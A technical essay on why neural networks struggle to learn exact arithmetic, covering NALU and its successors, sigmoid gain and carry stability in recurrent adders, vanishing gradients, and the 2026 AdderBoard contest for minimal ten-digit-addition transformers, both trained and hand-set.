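E[∂L/∂M̂] = E[∂L/∂W] × E[tanh(Ŵ)] × E[σ′(M̂)] = 0.

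This is an average over random starts and applies only to M̂. The gradient for Ŵ does not cancel in this way. The gradient for any particular M̂ is usually not zero, but it often points in an unhelpful direction. Suppose a weight should end at 1 and Ŵ starts at −0.3. Shrinking the negative weight reduces the loss, so gradient descent lowers M̂ and starts to switch off a required input. Once Ŵ has become positive, M̂ has to reverse this decrease.

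The formula also failed to push the weights towards −1, 0 and 1, which was the reason for using it. For each successful network, Madsen and Johansen measured the largest distance between any weight and the nearest of these three values. For addition with NALU's additive path, this distance averaged 0.23, hardly better than the 0.25 of plain linear layers and nearly half the maximum of 0.5. Such a network can still add correctly. An input that belongs to only one of the two sums has to reach the output with a total weight of 1, which two hidden units can split into 0.7 and 0.3 as well as 1 and 0. But nobody could read the calculation from those weights, and nothing forces the two parts to total exactly 1.

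Their Neural Addition Unit, or NAU, drops the tanh and the sigmoid. It uses plain weights and clamps them to the range from −1 to 1 during training. A penalty in the loss does the rest. It is the average over all weights of

min(|W|, 1 − |W|),

which is zero at −1, 0 and 1 and largest halfway between them. Its slope doesn't fade near the target. A weight of 0.99 gets as strong a push towards 1 as a weight of 0.6, and if a step overshoots, the clamp leaves the weight at exactly 1. That is the reverse of what happens with a saturating weight.

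The penalty can round a weight to the wrong value before the examples have had their effect. Madsen and Johansen therefore leave the penalty off until most weights should be on the right side of 0.5, then increase it gradually. For multiplication, they trained for a million steps before switching it on.

For products they use a different formula, the Neural Multiplication Unit or NMU:

z = Π(Wx + 1 − W), with every W clamped between 0 and 1.

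With W = 1 the factor is x, and with W = 0 it is 1, which leaves the product unchanged. The inputs −6, 3 and 5 with weights [1, 1, 0] give −6 × 3 × 1 = −18, with the correct sign and without logarithms. Madsen and Johansen deliberately designed the unit without division, because a negative weight in NALU's logarithmic path turns a small input into a huge output. For example, an input of 0.001 with a weight of −1 becomes 1,000. This disrupts training even when the task is multiplication.

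On the ten-weight function, the NMU passed on 94 of 100 seeds. NALU passed on 26, and its logarithmic path without the gate on 13. The successful NMU runs also needed fewer steps, with a median of 14,000 against 70,000 for NALU. The larger task used vectors of 100 numbers, trained on values between 1 and 2 and tested on values between 2 and 6. Over 100 seeds each, the pass rates were:

| Operation on the two sums | Linear layers | NALU's matching path, no gate | Full NALU | NAU or NAU with NMU |
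|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 100% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Subtraction | 7% | 100% | 14% | 100% |
| Multiplication | 0% | 31% | 0% | 98% |
| Division | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 7% for linear layers on subtraction is odd, since suitable weights exist and nothing saturates. Madsen and Johansen mention it but don't explain it. This result is a reason not to read too much into the one-weight calculation. A linear weight can approach its target value quickly, but two stacked linear layers trained with Adam may still miss a tolerance of 10⁻⁵.

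Most of the outright multiplication failures in the table came from allowing division, not from saturating weights. Madsen and Johansen tested this by changing the logarithmic path so that its weights were plain sigmoids between 0 and 1, which removes division but keeps the saturation. The pass rate rose from 31% to 100%. Saturation still slowed training and made the weights less precise, as the derivation predicts. The saturating version needed a median of 2.5 million steps, compared with 1.4 million for the NMU, and its worst weight was about 100 times further from a whole number. The NMU was also more reliable when the network had many more hidden units than the task needed.

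Training had little success with the gate either. Both paths improved at first, and then the gate moved to one almost at random, whatever the task. The closed path received no more gradient and could not recover. Putting the NAU and NMU behind the same kind of gate didn't solve this, and the pass rates were 62% on multiplication and 37% on addition. If each gate were right half the time, a layer with ten gates would get them all right about once in a thousand runs. Madsen and Johansen recommend stacking the units in a fixed order, so the designer chooses the operation.

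### The smallest possible test

The task with 100 inputs is difficult because the network has to pick the right inputs, carry out an operation and pass gradients through two layers. Mistry and colleagues reduced it to one unit with two inputs and one output. The unit trains for 50,000 steps on a single operation, with numbers from one of nine ranges, and then has to meet the 10⁻⁵ criterion outside that range. The experiment is run with 25 seeds per range. This became the standard benchmark for arithmetic units.

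The NAU passed every run on addition and subtraction, and iNALU every run on addition. No unit managed every range for multiplication or division.

The ranges 1.1 to 1.2 and −1.2 to −1.1 made subtraction especially hard. Mistry and colleagues attribute this to difficult loss landscapes for narrow ranges around 1. For weighted sums, one can work out that certain wrong weights fit the training examples almost as well as the right ones, because the inputs barely vary. For addition, using [1.2, 0.8] instead of [1, 1] gives an error of 0.2 × (x₁ − x₂), which is at most 0.02 between 1.1 and 1.2. On the test numbers, which go up to 6, the error can be almost 1. On the range from 1.1 to 1.2, the loss is about 3,200 times flatter when one weight grows and the other shrinks by the same amount than when both grow together. On the range from 1 to 2, the ratio is only 55.

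Even the units that had never failed before failed on some ranges when irrelevant inputs were added. With eight irrelevant inputs, the NAU failed to learn addition on the same two narrow ranges, and iNALU failed on several more.

Later designs have done better but are still not dependable. *An Investigation into Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, 2023) added randomness to multiplication units so that training would be less likely to settle on weights that fit the training range but fail outside it. *Learning Division with Neural Arithmetic Logic Modules* (Mistry, Farrahi and Hare, 2021) reports an average success rate of 91.6% for its best division unit over 225 training sets with irrelevant inputs. This is good progress on a hard training problem, but it is still worse than the hand-set logarithmic network, which divides any two positive numbers up to rounding.

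### Choosing from a short list

Curry's Domain Mixed Unit (DMU) performs the same operation on numbers and on their logarithms, and a trainable gate mixes the two results. For the benchmark, Curry froze the operand weights at [1, 1] for addition and multiplication and at [1, −1] for subtraction and division, so training only had to set the gate's two values. All 900 runs passed, across four operations, nine ranges and 25 seeds.

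Curry claims the best results on multiplication and division, but the earlier units in the comparison had to find their operand weights, whereas the DMU had them from the start. When Curry unfroze those weights, convergence was "greatly reduced", though the paper gives no figures. Curry attributes this to saddle points, where the loss is level but still falls in some direction, and for subtraction shows a slope that drives the second weight towards a wrong value. Even with the weights frozen, training for multiplication on the range from −0.2 to −0.1 got stuck at a mixture of 20% addition and 80% multiplication, which fits most of the products, until Curry made the gate sharper.

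There are two reasons to be cautious about the word "perfect". The pass mark varies with the operation and the range, and the loosest, for multiplication, is a mean squared error of 0.199, or a typical error of about 0.45. The DMU's average error on multiplication was far smaller. The printed formulas are also wrong for negative numbers. They add the absolute values of the inputs, so −1 and −2 would give 3. Curry reports success on negative ranges, so the code presumably handles signs differently.

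With its operand weights frozen, the DMU learns only which of two operations to perform, which is one bit of information. A NALU with two inputs has 18 combinations to choose from, given three useful values for each weight and two for the gate. The ten-weight function has only 3⁸ × 2² = 26,244 candidate solutions if the first-layer weights are −1, 0 or 1 and the other two are 0 or 1. A program could try them all on a few random examples in about a second, and the candidates that fit the examples would all compute the function exactly.

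Such a search is infeasible for the task with 100 inputs, where the first layer alone allows about 10⁹⁵ combinations. But the sum or difference of two partial sums is a weighted sum of the 100 inputs, so solving linear equations for 100 suitable examples gives every coefficient, and rounding to whole numbers makes them exact. The product of the two sums has 5,050 coefficients, one for each pair of inputs, and 5,050 examples are enough to determine them. By comparison, Madsen and Johansen's training used 128 new examples at every step for up to five million steps.

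These shortcuts all need the operands as numbers. An arithmetic unit can also pass gradients back to earlier layers that are still learning to produce numbers from images or text. Those layers have to be trained, because nobody can work out their weights by hand. Trask and colleagues trained networks on 169 written numbers to turn phrases such as "three hundred and thirty four" into values. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network, had an average error of 29.4 on new phrases, and adding a NALU on top reduced it to 0.41. For that example phrase, the NALU version's running estimate after each word was 3.05, 299.9, 301.3, 330.1 and 334. It had learned to add about 1.4 for the word "and", because a larger number always followed that word in the training phrases. Mistry and colleagues doubt that the NALU was doing arithmetic here, since the LSTM passed it a list of internal signals and not a number.

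## Saturating and steep activation functions in long calculations

An arithmetic unit computes its result in one or two layers, so a weight of 0.99999 instead of 1 causes little error for moderate numbers. But the serial adder uses the same carry unit once per column, so small errors can build up. If a linear unit with a weight of 0.99 copied the carry from each column to the next, a carry of 1 would shrink to about 0.5 after 69 columns, as close to 0 as to 1.

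Digital circuits also have to keep small errors from building up, in their case errors in voltage. They do this by restoring the signal at every stage, so that a slightly weak 1 comes out closer to full strength. In a neural network, a hard threshold restores the carry perfectly, but gradient descent can't train it. A sigmoid has a usable slope, and it partly restores the carry because it flattens near 0 and 1. Whether it restores the carry enough depends on how steep it is.

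### The gain at which a carry survives

The carry unit of the serial adder outputs 1 when the two bits and the incoming carry add up to at least 1.5. Replacing the step with a sigmoid σ gives

c′ = σ(g(a + b + c − 1.5)),

where c is the incoming carry, c′ is the outgoing one and the gain g sets the steepness. If both bits are 0 or both are 1, the bits determine the new carry. The difficult columns are those where the bits sum to 1, because there the unit has to pass on the old carry unchanged. In those columns the rule is

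c′ = σ(g(c − ½)).

The value ½ always maps to itself. To find out whether the rule has any other resting points, write u = 2c − 1, which is 1 for a carry and −1 for no carry. Since 2σ(x) − 1 = tanh(x/2), the rule becomes

u′ = tanh(gu/4).

For positive u, this curve has a slope of g/4 at 0 and bends downwards. If g is 4 or less, the curve lies below the line u′ = u, so u shrinks towards 0 and the carry fades towards ½. If g is greater than 4, the curve starts above the line and crosses it once as it approaches its limit of 1. The crossing is stable because values on either side move towards it. By symmetry, there is a second stable value for "no carry". The unit can therefore hold a carry indefinitely only if g is greater than 4.

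With g = 3, a carry of 1 becomes 0.82, 0.72, 0.66 and 0.62 over four such columns and 0.52 after ten. A carry of 0 rises to 0.48 over the same ten columns. In perfect arithmetic the two would always stay on opposite sides of ½, but even the slightest asymmetry eventually puts both on the same side. If the threshold is 1.51 instead of 1.5, the carry that started at 1 drops below ½ in the tenth column, and both carries end up at 0.47.

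With g = 10, the carry settles at 0.993 and a missing carry at 0.007. If the carry drops to 0.8, the next three columns raise it to 0.95, 0.989 and 0.993. The threshold can be wrong by up to 0.18 in either direction before one of the two stable values disappears.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, give the same condition for a single tanh unit that feeds its output back to itself with weight w: the unit has two stable states if w is greater than 1. For the carry unit, w is g/4. They also show that the unit keeps its sign as long as every outside input stays below a critical size, which grows with w. Such a unit stores little more than one bit. According to *Precision, Stability, and Generalization* (2024), information can become confined to the stable points.

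### A soft adder that is still exact

A sigmoid makes each carry slightly wrong, but with enough gain the errors don't accumulate. One way to prove this comes from Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, who borrow a convention from digital electronics. They define an interval of high values and an interval of low values, forbid everything in between, and check that every possible step leads from permitted values to the correct interval. For the carry unit with g = 10, let "low" mean at most 0.01 and "high" at least 0.99. There are four cases:

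| Sum of the two bits | Incoming carry | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | anything from 0 to 1 | at most σ(−5) = 0.0067 |
| 1 | low | at most σ(−4.9) = 0.0074 |
| 1 | high | at least σ(4.9) = 0.9926 |
| 2 | anything from 0 to 1 | at least σ(5) = 0.9933 |

Every outgoing carry is within the permitted interval, so by induction no carry is off by more than 0.01. The adder's other two hidden units can use the same gain and make errors of the same size. The weighted sum for each output bit is then within 0.03 of 0 or 1, and a final threshold at ½ gives the right bit. So this adder is exact on whole numbers of any length, although every hidden unit has a smooth activation and no weight is larger than 25.

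The method extends beyond addition to finite automata, which are machines that read one symbol at a time and move between a fixed number of states according to a table. The serial adder is one such machine, with two states, carry and no carry. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles proved that a sigmoid network can accept exactly the same strings as a given automaton. They set only a small subset of the weights, and illustrated the method with random automata of 10, 100 and 1,000 states. *On the Computational Complexity and Formal Hierarchy* (2023) gives a similar theorem for networks of bounded precision, with n + 1 neurons for n states.

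Larger automata need more gain, because several units that should be at 0 each add a small error to the same sum. Carrasco and colleagues found that the minimum gain rises with the number of states that can lead to the same next state, but more slowly than the logarithm of that number. They wanted the weights as small as possible because a programmer might set part of a network by hand and then train the whole network, which saturated units would make difficult.

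*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) goes to the opposite extreme and multiplies all the weights of a network by a factor N that tends to infinity. The sigmoids then become steps, and the network becomes a discrete machine that can be analysed on paper. For the carry unit, N is the gain g. A network of k tanh units has at most 2ᵏ states in this limit, and addition needs only two. Merrill proves that for any maximum length, some finite N makes the network agree with its limit. For the adder, the four cases above show that one gain works for all lengths, which is a stronger result.

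Trained networks need not resemble their discrete limits, as Merrill's own experiment shows. The task was to read a run of a's followed by an equally long run of b's and predict the c that comes next. This requires remembering a count that can be arbitrarily large, which a machine with finitely many states can't do. Even so, a simple recurrent network with two tanh units learned from runs of up to 1,000 letters and scored 100% on runs of 2,000 to 2,200. It evidently stored the count in small differences in its state, because its accuracy fell to 49.9% when Merrill added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the state. An LSTM, whose memory cell is not confined to a fixed range, still scored 99.9% with the noise. Multiplying the simple network's weights by a large factor would have destroyed its method of counting, so the discrete limit describes what a network can do robustly, which may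 be less than what it has learned to do.

### Why a protected carry is hard to learn

Gradient descent changes an early step of a calculation according to how a small change there would affect the final error. In a column whose bits sum to 1, the effect of the old carry on the new one is the slope of the sigmoid,

dc′/dc = g c′(1 − c′).

At g = 10 and c′ = 0.993, this is 0.07. An error in the carry therefore shrinks to 7% of its size in each column, which is why the adder works. But the learning signal shrinks to 7% as well, because it passes through the same slope in the other direction. The table shows the trade-off for a carry that has already settled:

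| Gain | Stable value of a carry | Threshold error it survives | Signal left after one column | After ten columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none, fades to 0.5 | none | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.855 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.929 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.30 | 0.0009 | 4 × 10⁻³¹ |

No choice of gain lets a network both store a value reliably and keep the gradient from vanishing over a long calculation. If a stored value recovers from small disturbances, the slope there has to be less than 1, and the product of many such slopes goes to zero. Bengio and colleagues prove for recurrent systems in general that if a system stores a bit in a way that resists noise, the gradient with respect to past events vanishes. The result also covers systems that jump between stable states like a finite automaton, as an adder does when a carry begins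 or ends.

Adam could still train saturating weights in the arithmetic units, but it helps much less here. The carry unit uses the same weights for every column, so the gradient for each weight is the sum of contributions from all the columns. Adam rescales only this sum, so it can't make the contribution from ten columns back any larger relative to the contribution from the last column.

Bengio and colleagues tested the problem on a single tanh unit that had to remember one bit. Training could adjust the inputs for the first three steps, noise followed until step 20, and the output then had to be near 0.8 or −0.8. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was large or the feedback weight started out small. In a second experiment, which started from a weight of 1.25, training became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer. That weight corresponds to a gain of 5, at which a steady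 input of only 0.08 can flip the unit, and the noise was considerably larger than that. Some of these failures may therefore have happened because noise flipped the stored bit, rather than because the gradients vanished.

The argument is weaker for addition than it first appears. If the training examples supply the correct sum bit for every column, a wrong carry causes an error in the very next column, so the error signal has to travel back only one step. The rule is also the same in every column, so a network can learn everything it needs for long carry chains from short ones. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that starting with short sequences quickly brings a network to the right region. Vanishing gradients matter most when the only feedback comes at the end, for example if the network outputs only whether the whole sum overflows.

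Parity, the question of whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s, illustrates the difference. Bengio and colleagues gave their networks the correct answer only at the end of each string, and none of their three gradient methods for smooth units solved the task. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained networks that had to give the answer after every symbol, and gradient descent reached 100%. Their networks had 20 recurrent units instead of two, so the feedback may not be the whole explanation. The standard recurrent networks that Lan and colleagues trained on binary addition failed even with feedback in every column.

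Bengio and colleagues recommend building anything already known about the solution into the network's connections and starting weights, because the learning problem is so difficult.

### Starting soft and sharpening later

Ordinary training sometimes produces nearly discrete values by itself. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) reports that LSTM language models trained on natural text end up with gates tightly clustered around discrete values. But on a task that demands exactness, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, rarely saw it happen. They trained ten single-cell LSTMs to keep track of open brackets in sequences of up to 50 symbols. All ten were almost perfect up to 100 symbols, and all ten failed on every sequence of 1,000, on average after about 917 symbols. To count exactly, the gate that keeps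 the old count has to saturate at 1. A quick inspection found saturation in only a few networks, and longer training didn't solve the problem. (Removing the saturating functions doesn't guarantee exactness either, since trained linear counters only come close to the right weights, as El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, found.)

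One remedy is to train with a low gain, so that gradients still get through, and then raise it. Carrasco and colleagues describe a training method by Arai and Nakano based on the observation that a network becomes a stable automaton once the gain passes a certain finite value, though they note that Arai and Nakano gave no rigorous proof. Raising the gain is safe only if training has already put the thresholds in roughly the right places. If the learned carry threshold is 1.3 or 1.7, raising the gain produces a perfect adder, but if it is 0.9, every column with a single 1 will produce a carry.

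Oliva and Lago-Fernández get a similar effect by adding noise to the input of each tanh unit during training, in proportion to the unit's previous output. Near the middle of the curve, where tanh is steep, the noise passes through to the output. Near −1 and 1 it has almost no effect, so the network can reduce its loss by moving its units there. A separate penalty on the weights pushes the outputs of unnecessary units to zero, where they receive no noise.

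They used this method for addition in bases 2 and 4, feeding in the digits one column at a time from the lowest. The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training and validation data. In the base-4 network, only 6 of the 20 recurrent units were active, with values always near −1 or 1, and only one of them fed back into the recurrent layer. That unit presumably holds the carry, like the single feedback unit in the hand-set serial adder. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández moved the state of the base-4 network away from its usual values, it returned to them within a few steps.

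On two simpler tasks, the networks made no errors on strings of a million symbols after training on strings of at most 100. Standard LSTMs eventually failed on both. The paper reports no such test for addition, but the rapid recovery suggests that the networks would do well. It is less clear how reliably the method finds a solution, because the paper doesn't report how many runs failed. For some tests, the results were better when the noise started at zero and increased during training, which again favours starting with soft activations.

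### Hard limits, and whether stiffness makes training reliable

Some activation functions reach their limits exactly. One is the hard sigmoid, a straight slope cut off at 0 and 1. If the carry rule uses such a function with slope s at its centre, any s above 1 restores the carry to exactly 0 or 1 after finitely many columns. With s = 2, a carry of 0.8 becomes 1 in one step. The learning signal then doubles in each column where the function is on its slope, and is zero beyond the cut-off.

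Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried hard activation functions on binary multiplication. The Neural GPU is a recurrent network that repeatedly updates all positions of the input in parallel, using the same weights each time. They replaced all its sigmoids and tanhs with hard versions and added a small penalty for units that saturate. The penalty keeps units on the slope, where they can still learn, instead of pushing them towards their limits. (The printed formula takes a minimum where the stated purpose requires a maximum.) The penalty's total weight in the loss is one hundredth that of the errors.

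The networks trained on factors of up to 20 bits and were tested on factors of 200 bits. With hard activation functions and a saturation cost, all five runs got nearly 100% of the output bits right. With ordinary soft functions, the network fitted the training examples easily but did poorly on the longer numbers. With hard functions and no saturation cost, training was unstable, never converged to 100%, and slowly got worse after 6,000 steps.

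This comparison is a fairly direct test of tatjam's suggestion that training becomes reliable when the functions are stiff enough. Stiffness made the learned procedure work on longer numbers, but by itself it made training less reliable. The learned arithmetic was also inexact. On inputs ten times longer still, the best of the five networks got 19 of 1,024 products wrong, and most of the networks made occasional errors even on short examples, including some from the training set.

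### Rounding the state between steps

A programmer can also leave the functions soft and round the state after every step. If the soft adder rounds the carry to 0 or 1 in each column, any positive gain is enough. With g = 3, a carry of 1 comes out as 0.82, and rounding restores it to 1 before the next column can weaken it further. A gentler version of rounding, like the one in *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), uses an attractor net, a small network whose activity settles into one of several stable patterns.

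Rounding during training blocks the learning signal, as a hard threshold does. Bengio and colleagues addressed this problem for threshold units with an artificial gradient. When a signal arrives from later steps, the unit randomly converts it into a signal to flip or stay the same, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the incoming signal. The converted signals don't fade as they travel back through a feedback loop. Of the methods they tried, only this one and simulated annealing, a random search that took about ten times as long, solved their parity task. They presented these results as preliminary.

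Rounding also requires a short list of valid values to round to. *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) includes Siegelmann and Sontag's hand-set design, which stores a stack of symbols as one fraction and changes it with weighted sums and a function clamped between 0 and 1. As the stack grows, the valid fractions become more numerous and closer together, so a tall enough stack exceeds the precision of any fixed number format. A carry, by contrast, has only two values, and they are as far apart as the unit's range allows. Even then, rounding helps only if the network gets each column nearly right. If the soft carry comes out at 0.4 when it should be 1, rounding turns it into 0, and every later column receives a wrong carry that looks valid.

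## Ten-digit addition by transformers, set by hand and trained

The transformers behind today's language models output one symbol at a time. The surrounding program appends each symbol to the input and runs the model again on the longer text. This rounds the model's state between steps, so small errors inside the network disappear as long as the right symbol comes out. In 2026, a public contest produced dozens of tiny transformers for ten-digit addition, some trained and some with weights set by hand.

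Dimitris Papailiopoulos gave two AI coding agents the same prompt: train the smallest transformer that adds two ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. Claude Code produced a network with 6,080 parameters (adjustable numbers), and Codex produced one with 1,644. The experiment led him to set up AdderBoard, a contest with separate leaderboards for trained and hand-set networks. A network qualifies if it gets at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right, and the qualifying network with the fewest parameters wins. The test program also runs ten edge cases.

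That threshold is lenient. About 0.3% of random sums require a carry to cross three neighbouring columns that each add up to 9, and a network that got all of these sums wrong would still qualify easily. Even so, most of the leading entries got every test sum right.

### Aligning, adding and carrying

A transformer first turns each symbol, or token, into a short list of numbers called its embedding. An attention layer then combines information from different positions. Each position i computes a query qᵢ, and each position j up to and including i supplies a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The output at position i is a weighted average of the values:

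outᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ).

A layer can contain several attention mechanisms side by side, called heads. Attention by itself depends little on token order, so designers usually add a position code to each embedding or adjust the attention scores by distance. After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. At the end, the model computes a score for every possible next token, and the program picks the token with the highest score.

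Papailiopoulos divides addition into three tasks. Attention can align the digits, the feed-forward network can add each pair, and the step-by-step output can pass on the carry.

The smallest design so far follows this division closely and has five parameters. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, reports that an AI agent worked out the design from the rules in eight minutes, for $1.05. The input lists each operand's digits from the units upwards and then adds a 0, so each operand takes 11 places. The answer follows in the same order. A fixed position code that repeats every 11 places therefore gives all the digits in a column the same code, and attention aligns them by matching these codes.

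One head averages the two operand digits in the current column, and the network doubles the average to get their sum. The other head covers the previous column, where the network has already written the answer digit. Let s be the sum of that column's two operand digits and o its answer digit. Then s − o is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry, and 0 or −1 otherwise. The network computes a third of this difference and passes it through a steep sigmoid with its threshold at 1.5, which gives a carry very close to 1 or 0.

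For 289 + 173, the units digits add up to 12, and the network writes 2. Since 12 − 2 = 10, there is a carry. The tens digits add up to 15, and the carry makes 16, so the network writes 6. Since 15 − 6 = 9, there is another carry. The hundreds digits add up to 3, and the carry makes 4, so the network writes 4.

For a total of 16, the design must write 6, the remainder after division by 10. It finds the remainder by placing the digits around a circle, with digit k at an angle of k × 36°. A total of 16 has an angle of 16 × 36° = 576°, which is the same direction as 216°, the angle for 6. Each digit's score is the cosine of the difference between its angle and the total's, so 6 scores the highest.

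The five parameters are the angle of 36°, the factor 2, the sharpness of the attention, and the steepness and threshold of the sigmoid. The network got all 10,010 sums right on each of three test sets, and Ganesan submitted it to AdderBoard. With the other four parameters held fixed, the angle could be wrong by nearly 5%, or the factor 2 by nearly 3%, without changing any answer.

### An adder without carries

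Alex Litzenberger's 36-parameter model, described in *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition*, forms the total as a single quantity and then extracts the digits, starting with the leading one, without ever computing a carry. Leading zeros pad each operand to ten digits and the answer to eleven.

The first step is to produce the powers of ten. Litzenberger did this with ALiBi, a standard method that lowers an attention score by a fixed amount for each place of distance. Attention exponentiates the scores, so setting this amount to log 10 (about 2.303) divides the attention weight by 10 for each additional place. One head attends to the start marker, the plus sign and the equals sign, which are 11 places apart. Its output resets after each of them and then shrinks tenfold with each digit.

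Ordinary attention would change these ratios because it divides by the sum of all the exponentials. Litzenberger therefore added 1 to the divisor and lowered the scores by 30. The exponentials then add up to less than 10⁻¹³, so the divisor is practically 1. If the scores were not lowered, the weights one and two places after the start marker would be 0.1/1.1 = 0.0909 and 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099, and their ratio would be 9.2 instead of 10.

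The feed-forward layer is gated, so it can multiply two signals, which allows it to scale a digit by its place value. The second attention layer weights all positions equally. This produces an average rather than a sum, so the model also divides the candidate digits by the number of positions before comparing them. Digits after the equals sign count as negative, so the running total is always the amount still to be written.

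If R is that amount and the next digit has place value 10ᵏ, each candidate digit d gets the score

−|R − (d + ½) × 10ᵏ|.

Litzenberger's example is 7650676663 + 0149460439 = 07800137102. After the leading 0, R is 7,800,137,102. The closest candidate is 7.5 billion, so the model writes 7, whereas ordinary rounding would have given 8. The remaining 800,137,102 is 8.0014 in units of 10⁸, which is 0.4986 from 8.5 and 0.5014 from 7.5, so the model writes 8. The two distances are equal when a digit is the last one or is followed only by zeros. Litzenberger notes that the last digit has to round up. Adding half a unit to the total would break all of these ties.

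The model needs double precision because these margins are so narrow. In single precision, neighbouring values near ten billion are 1,024 apart, so 9,999,999,999 rounds to 10,000,000,000. The model would then begin the answer to 9999999999 + 0 with a 1.

The ratio between neighbouring places also has to be accurate to about one part in 20 billion for the model to get every ten-digit sum right, even with the half-unit adjustment. If the ratio were 10.000001, ten units in one column would fall just short of one unit in the next, and the model would write a 0 where the 1 belongs in 900,000,000 + 100,000,000.

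### From 6,080 trained parameters to 57

The trained networks shrank quickly. In this selection from AdderBoard's list, the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the network:

| Parameters | Accuracy | Some of the features |
|---|---|---|
| 6,080 | 100% | two layers, width 16 |
| 1,644 | 99.04% | one layer, each pair of digits as a single token |
| 777 | 99.69% | width 7, curriculum |
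| 311 | 99.999% | width 4, each matrix a product of two thinner ones |
| 122 | 99.95% | width 3 |
| 67 | 100% | width 5, circular digit embedding, many carries in training |
| 62 | 100% | width 3, circular digit embedding, more tied weights |

Several researchers saw accuracy change sharply at around 800 parameters. Later entries succeeded with less than a tenth as many, so the sharp change must have come from the early designs and training methods, not from addition itself.

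On 16 April 2026, the leaderboard's records for fewest parameters were 62 for a trained network, by the user tbukic, and 10 for a hand-set one, by lokimorty. In March, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had described a trained network with 57 parameters that was not on the leaderboard. Its training started from random weights, and it got all 10,010 test sums right.

One saving came from the digit embeddings. A table with two numbers for each of ten digits has 20 parameters, but MicroAdder places the digits on an arc:

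embedding(d) = [A cos(α + dβ), A sin(α + dβ)].

Training only has to find the radius A, the starting angle α and the step β. The order of the digits is built in, so 4 always lies between 3 and 5. The trained arc covers 69.3°, with 7.7° between consecutive digits. Ganesan's digits go all the way round the circle, so 12 falls at the same point as 2. On MicroAdder's arc, 12 would lie beyond 9, so the network has to subtract the 10 another way. Zarechnev attributes carry detection to the two feed-forward units, and with only one unit the accuracy per token was 60%.

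Tying weights, which means using the same numbers in several places, saved more parameters. In the 57-parameter network, one matrix of ten numbers computes the attention values, helps compute the output scores and serves as the second layer of the feed-forward network. Zarechnev had found that the matrices for two of these roles were quite different in an untied network, which suggested that tying them would fail. But training with the shared matrix produced another solution that worked.

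Such changes were hard to plan. Sharing one set of normalisation weights across the whole network failed at 170 parameters, with 61.5% accuracy, but worked at 74 parameters. Zarechnev therefore had to retest every constraint at each new size.

Many of the constraints came from inspecting trained networks. The digits originally lay on an ellipse with two trainable radii. Training made the radii equal to within 0.5%, so Zarechnev replaced them with one. One row of the query-key matrix had shrunk almost to zero, so it could be removed. The position code had four trainable numbers, and training left some of them near simple values, such as 3.56 and 0.17. Zarechnev fixed those two at 3.5 and 0.15 and froze the other two as well, so none of the four counted as parameters any longer. The smaller "trained" network is therefore partly set by hand, based on what earlier training had found.

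### Teaching the carry

Long carry chains are so rare in random sums that errors on them barely affect the loss.

MicroAdder trains on short numbers first, and 80% of its early examples are rich in carries. In *MicroAdder*'s code repository, Zarechnev (user name evindor) writes that the extra carries fade out steadily between steps 15,000 and 45,000. An earlier version started with 30% and removed the extra carries whenever accuracy on individual tokens exceeded 90%. At high shares of carries, this rule created a loop in which accuracy fell after the program removed the extra carries and rose after it restored them, which led it to remove them again.

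Even with a good schedule, a typical network spends about 20,000 steps getting 50% to 70% of the tokens right but hardly any complete sums. The share of correct sums then jumps from near zero to over 90% within a few thousand steps, a pattern called grokking. In the 57-parameter run, this happened at step 44,000 of 60,000. The run took about five minutes on one graphics processor.

Zarechnev reports that the new curriculum raised the success rate from about 10% of seeds to 100%. The 100% comes from three seeds, all with a 74-parameter network. If the true rate were still 10%, three successes in a row would happen once in a thousand attempts, so the improvement is probably real. But a method that works half the time would produce the same result once in eight attempts. Zarechnev changed both the share of carries and the rule for removing them, so it is unclear which helped more. For the 67-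 and 57-parameter versions, the repository lists one successful seed each and no count of failures.

The write-up is inconsistent about how the trained networks carry. According to its introduction, a one-layer transformer can't pass carries through its earlier outputs and has to work them out from the operands, but according to its later discussion, one trained network does pass them through its outputs. Ganesan's design proves that this is possible when the units come first, because the operand digits in the previous column and the output digit written there determine the carry.

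### What the parameter count leaves out

Zarechnev calls the difference between trained and hand-set sizes the "discoverability gap" and interprets it as the result of not knowing the solution in advance. By this measure, the 57-parameter network is 1.43 times as large as a hand-set design with 40. The 10-parameter entry shows that addition can be represented with fewer than the 36 to 40 parameters that Zarechnev treats as the minimum.

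The ratio of trained to hand-set parameters has changed a lot as people found smaller networks of either kind. In ks2048's thread on Hacker News (2026), a reader noted that 1,644 to 36 is a ratio of about 45, and asked whether enough clever people could build by hand a version of a leading language model at a forty-fifth of the size. Litzenberger doubted that the reduction would scale that well, and pointed out that the 311-parameter trained network had already brought the ratio down to 8.6. The ratio was 6.2 in April, and is 11.4 with the 57-parameter trained network and the 5-parameter hand-set one.

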